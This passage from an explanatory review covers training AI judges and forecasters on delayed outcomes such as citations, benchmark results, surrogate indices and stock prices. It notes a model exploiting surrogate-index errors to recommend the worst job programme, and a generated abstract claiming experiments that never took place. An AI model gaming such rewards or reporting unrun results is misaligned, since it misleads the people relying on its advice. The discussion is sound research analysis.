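The judge also became better at predicting which papers would attract more attention online (from 78.1% to 86.3%) and which would get higher scores from a conference's reviewers (from 76.8% to 88.5%). It seems to have learned what appeals to other people, which depends on a paper's quality but also on its topic and timing. The authors' fame can't explain all of the improvement. Training still added 8 to 12 points when both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, or when they covered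 closely matched topics.

The evidence that the Thinker proposes better research is weaker. A panel of three language models rated its ideas above those of the same model before training in 81.5% of comparisons. But a Thinker trained with a judge that was not trained on citations won 73.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on citations. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. In one published example, a panel model praised the winning idea as "better-branded", and the winning abstract describes successful experiments that never took place.

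A language model may also rate an idea differently from a scientist. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained separate reward models on the ratings of two PhD researchers and three language models. The reward models trained on language models' ratings ranked pairs of ideas in the same order as one of the researchers only 46 to 62% of the time, compared with 75% for the one trained on the other researcher's ratings. These ratings show which ideas the researchers liked, and those ideas might still have failed.

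### Learning from experimental results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used benchmark results instead of citations. Their system takes a research goal and two ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and predicts which idea will score higher on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a program that searches earlier papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-4.1 got about 51% of these pairs right before fine-tuning, and the full system got 77%, again counting a pair only if the answer was right with the ideas in either order.

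Twenty-five experts judged 45 harder pairs on five topics in language processing, with five experts spending about nine minutes each on every pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Picking the most accurate expert on each topic after the fact would have given 27 correct answers (60.0%). The system's seven-pair lead over the majority vote could be luck, so its result on the full test set is more convincing than this comparison.

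The pairs came from published papers, in which the authors' own method usually wins. Ideas that failed completely mostly go unpublished, so their results are missing, like the repayment records of rejected loan applicants. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 33 pairs from an unpublished set of projects, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. It was right on 21 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

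A much smaller model can learn the same task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on results from public leaderboards. Its accuracy rose from about 20% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1%. But the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas. On 705 pairs from other fields, in papers published in 2024 or later, the trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The later dates, the unfamiliar fields or the closer results within each pair could explain the drop.

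Mule and colleagues also trained versions that had to explain their answers. The one that did best on the later pairs (49.1%) also scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set, so some of what it learned carried over. But its explanations became short and shallow during training, such as that one idea was "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates.

### Hindsight and individual taste

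A citation count or benchmark result shows which idea did better but not why. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses more information about what happened afterwards. A student model judges proposals, mostly in quantum research, using only information available when each was written. A teacher model is also given the later results, follow-up work and citations. It identifies why the student's judgments were wrong and rewrites the student's scoring guide and rules. The researchers reject revisions that reveal an outcome and keep only those that improve the student's judgments of other proposals.

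With one small model, the student got 66.7% of pairs right when the teacher had the later evidence and 53.3% when it didn't. Without any revisions, the student got 56.7%. All three figures are multiples of one-thirtieth, so the test may have had only 30 pairs, in which case the student's scores with the two teachers differed by four pairs. The "right" answers were the verdicts of a panel of language models that had read the later evidence, so the experiment shows that the student learned to agree with a better-informed panel.

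Fan and colleagues then adapted the student to seven researchers, using 15 choices from each, but its score for predicting their other choices rose only from 0.680 to 0.693. Two of the researchers had made opposite choices between the same proposals. If one cares most about novelty and the other about wide use, later events can't show that either was wrong, just as knowing whether a patient returned to the hospital doesn't tell us how much a wasted hospital day should count.

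### Where citations and results would disagree

A method that slightly improves scores on a test few people use has a good result but will probably get few citations. A paper with a bold but mistaken claim may get hundreds, including those from papers that refute it. A judge trained on citations would prefer the mistaken paper to the method, unlike one trained on results.

The two signals also measure different things. Wen and colleagues compare two methods for the same goal, so their system doesn't learn whether the goal is worth pursuing. Citations give some information about that, because scientists tend to cite work on problems they care about. A scientist choosing what to do next needs to know both whether an idea will work and whether it will matter if it does.

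A judge that predicts citations can also influence them. If funders funded the ideas it preferred, more people would work on those topics and cite one another, which would make the judge's predictions look more accurate. Using a system to predict benchmark results doesn't change them in this way, but it does change which experiments people run, and so which results later systems can learn from.

Researchers could measure how often citations and results disagree by taking pairs of methods published within three months of each other and checking whether the one with better results also got more citations. If it did in 90% of pairs, a trainer could use whichever signal was easier to collect. If it did in only 55%, a judge trained on citations would be little help in telling which methods work.

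### How early indicators stand in for late outcomes

Early citations are one example of an indicator that arrives before the outcome people care about. Doctors use tumour size in place of survival, and education officials use test scores in place of adult earnings. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a way to combine several such indicators. Past records show how early results relate to the late outcome, and an experiment shows how a programme changes the early results. If *μ*(*s*) is the average late outcome among past people with early results *s*, the programme's estimated long-term effect is

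average *μ*(*s*) with the programme − average *μ*(*s*) without it.

The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold. People who did and didn't get the programme must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The programme must affect the late outcome only through the early results. Early results must also predict late ones in the same way for people in the experiment as for people in the records.

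Athey and colleagues tested whether early results can be used to estimate long-term effects, using a job-training programme in California that had tracked people for nine years. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and estimated them from its early results and the records of three other sites. Six quarters of early data gave an estimate close to the true effect. For employment rates, the standard error was 35% smaller than with nine years of data, because much of what happens to people later is unrelated to the programme.

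A trainer could use such an index to reward a model's advice within months, but the reward would be wrong if an assumption failed. Suppose that in past records, 80% of people with a job six months after asking for help are employed nine years later, compared with 40% of those without one. An index based on employment at six months would then judge two invented programmes like this:

| Programme | Employed at six months | Index's prediction for year nine | Actually employed in year nine |
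|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Quick placement in temporary jobs | 70% | 68% | 54% |
| Two-year nursing course | 40% | 56% | 77% |

The predicted employment rate for quick placement is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%. But the jobs are temporary, and only 60% of the people who took them are employed in year nine. Most of the nursing students have no job at six months because they are still studying, but 75% of those without a job at that point later find work. A model rewarded according to the index would learn to recommend quick placement, the worst of the three options.

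Adding indicators, such as whether a job is permanent and whether someone is taking a course, could fix the problem in this example. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a company that wanted to raise its revenue over 18 months. An index of early indicators estimated the long-term effect well, but choosing customers by their revenue in the first six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach. A trainer still has to know which indicators are missing, because a model could exploit mistakes in the index, just as it could exploit mistakes in a simulator.

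### How often early indicators mislead

Online companies have probably compared early and late results more often than anyone else, because they run thousands of randomised experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from such companies. Most of the experts thought effects rarely change direction over time. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content, aggressive charging in games, and prices.

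In one experiment, Facebook weakened the rules against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month they were more active by most measures, and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was above the comparison group's.

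The figures that support early indicators are also less impressive than they first appear. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that at Netflix, an index of early indicators matched the two-month results about 95% of the time on whether a change had a clear effect. But always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The index caught 65% of the real improvements, and 79% of the changes it favoured were real improvements. Two months is also much shorter than the nine years of the job-training study.

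Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that few companies have run enough of them to learn which early indicators to trust. Governments and hospitals can run far fewer than companies can. A company deciding whether to merge with a rival may have no comparable experiment.

### Few independent cases and a changed world

Even a trainer who waits for the real outcomes may not learn much from them, because slow outcomes often share the same luck. If *n* outcomes each have a correlation of *ρ* with every other, they reveal as much about the average success rate as

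*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent outcomes. Suppose an investor backed 1,000 start-ups in 2006 and checked on them in 2016. They all went through the same financial crisis, so their results might have a correlation of 0.05. They would then be worth about 20 independent cases, and 2,000 start-ups would still be worth about 20. The investor would need start-ups from other decades, and detailed records cover only a few.

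Asking for several forecasts of the same event doesn't solve this either. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast 1,028 events on several dates each, making 3,965 forecasts in total. This worked better than using one date per event, because the model practised with different amounts of evidence. But there were still only 1,028 outcomes, and a surprising outcome counted against every sensible forecast of that event. Half of the training forecasts were also made no more than about eight days before the outcome.

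When results take ten years, even the newest ones concern decisions made ten years ago, and the world may have changed since then. By the time the wells near the clay-lined landfill became contaminated in 2007, county boards may already have been choosing between newer liner materials. An early indicator can also go out of date, because learning what it predicts requires waiting for the late outcomes.

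Research judgment may become outdated even faster. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the older GPT-3.5 on the same pairs they used for GPT-4.1, and its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better partly because its training data included more recent research, though it was also a stronger model. The judge that Tong and colleagues trained on papers up to 2024 still performed well on papers from 2025, but those are only one year newer.

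### Accuracy at longer horizons

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models' forecasts were generally more accurate closer to the event, as one would expect with more information available. Chandak and colleagues found that their trained models did gradually worse from month to month on questions settled between May and August 2025. But the later months had fewer questions and were further from the models' training data, so the longer wait may not have caused the decline.

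The most detailed figures come from Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* They trained two models on past share prices and tested them on periods of 1 to 126 trading days (about six months). A forecast scores 0 if its direction is wrong and up to 100 if its direction is right, depending on how close it is to the actual move. For example, predicting a 3% rise before a 5% rise scores 75.

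| Model | Score at 1–10 trading days | Score at 21–126 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3, without this training | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The trained models lost 4 to 6 points over the longer periods, while GLM-5.3 gained more than 8 and overtook them. But GLM-5.3 came out after the test period began, so its training data may include some of the outcomes. The scores of the three leading models without this training fell by 15 to 45 points between the first test period and the last, which would fit that explanation.

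Guo and colleagues had also used the outcomes to select cases in which the evidence pointed to the correct forecast. On all 412 candidate cases from the last period, the larger trained model scored 35.2, a simple rule that follows recent price trends scored 28.3, and the smaller trained model scored 25.9. Training also covered the full range of forecast periods, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained only on ten-day forecasts could make six-month ones.

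Training on short-term forecasts may not prepare a model for long-term ones. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict physical and similar systems one step at a time. It proves that models trained on long forecasts also do well on short ones, but models trained on short forecasts do worse on long ones. Long forecasts are also harder to train on. Language models don't forecast elections one step at a time, so the result may not apply to them.

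ForecastBench could provide a direct test, because its questions call for forecasts of the same statistic at eight dates. Researchers could train one copy of a model only on outcomes that arrive within a month, leave another copy unchanged, and compare their Brier scores at each date. When *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used 200 of these questions, results existed for only the first three dates, at 7, 30 and 90 days. Those three dates would be enough to show whether the trained copy's advantage shrinks as the wait gets longer. If most of the advantage disappeared by 90 days, there would be little reason to trust the same training for a decision whose results take nine years.
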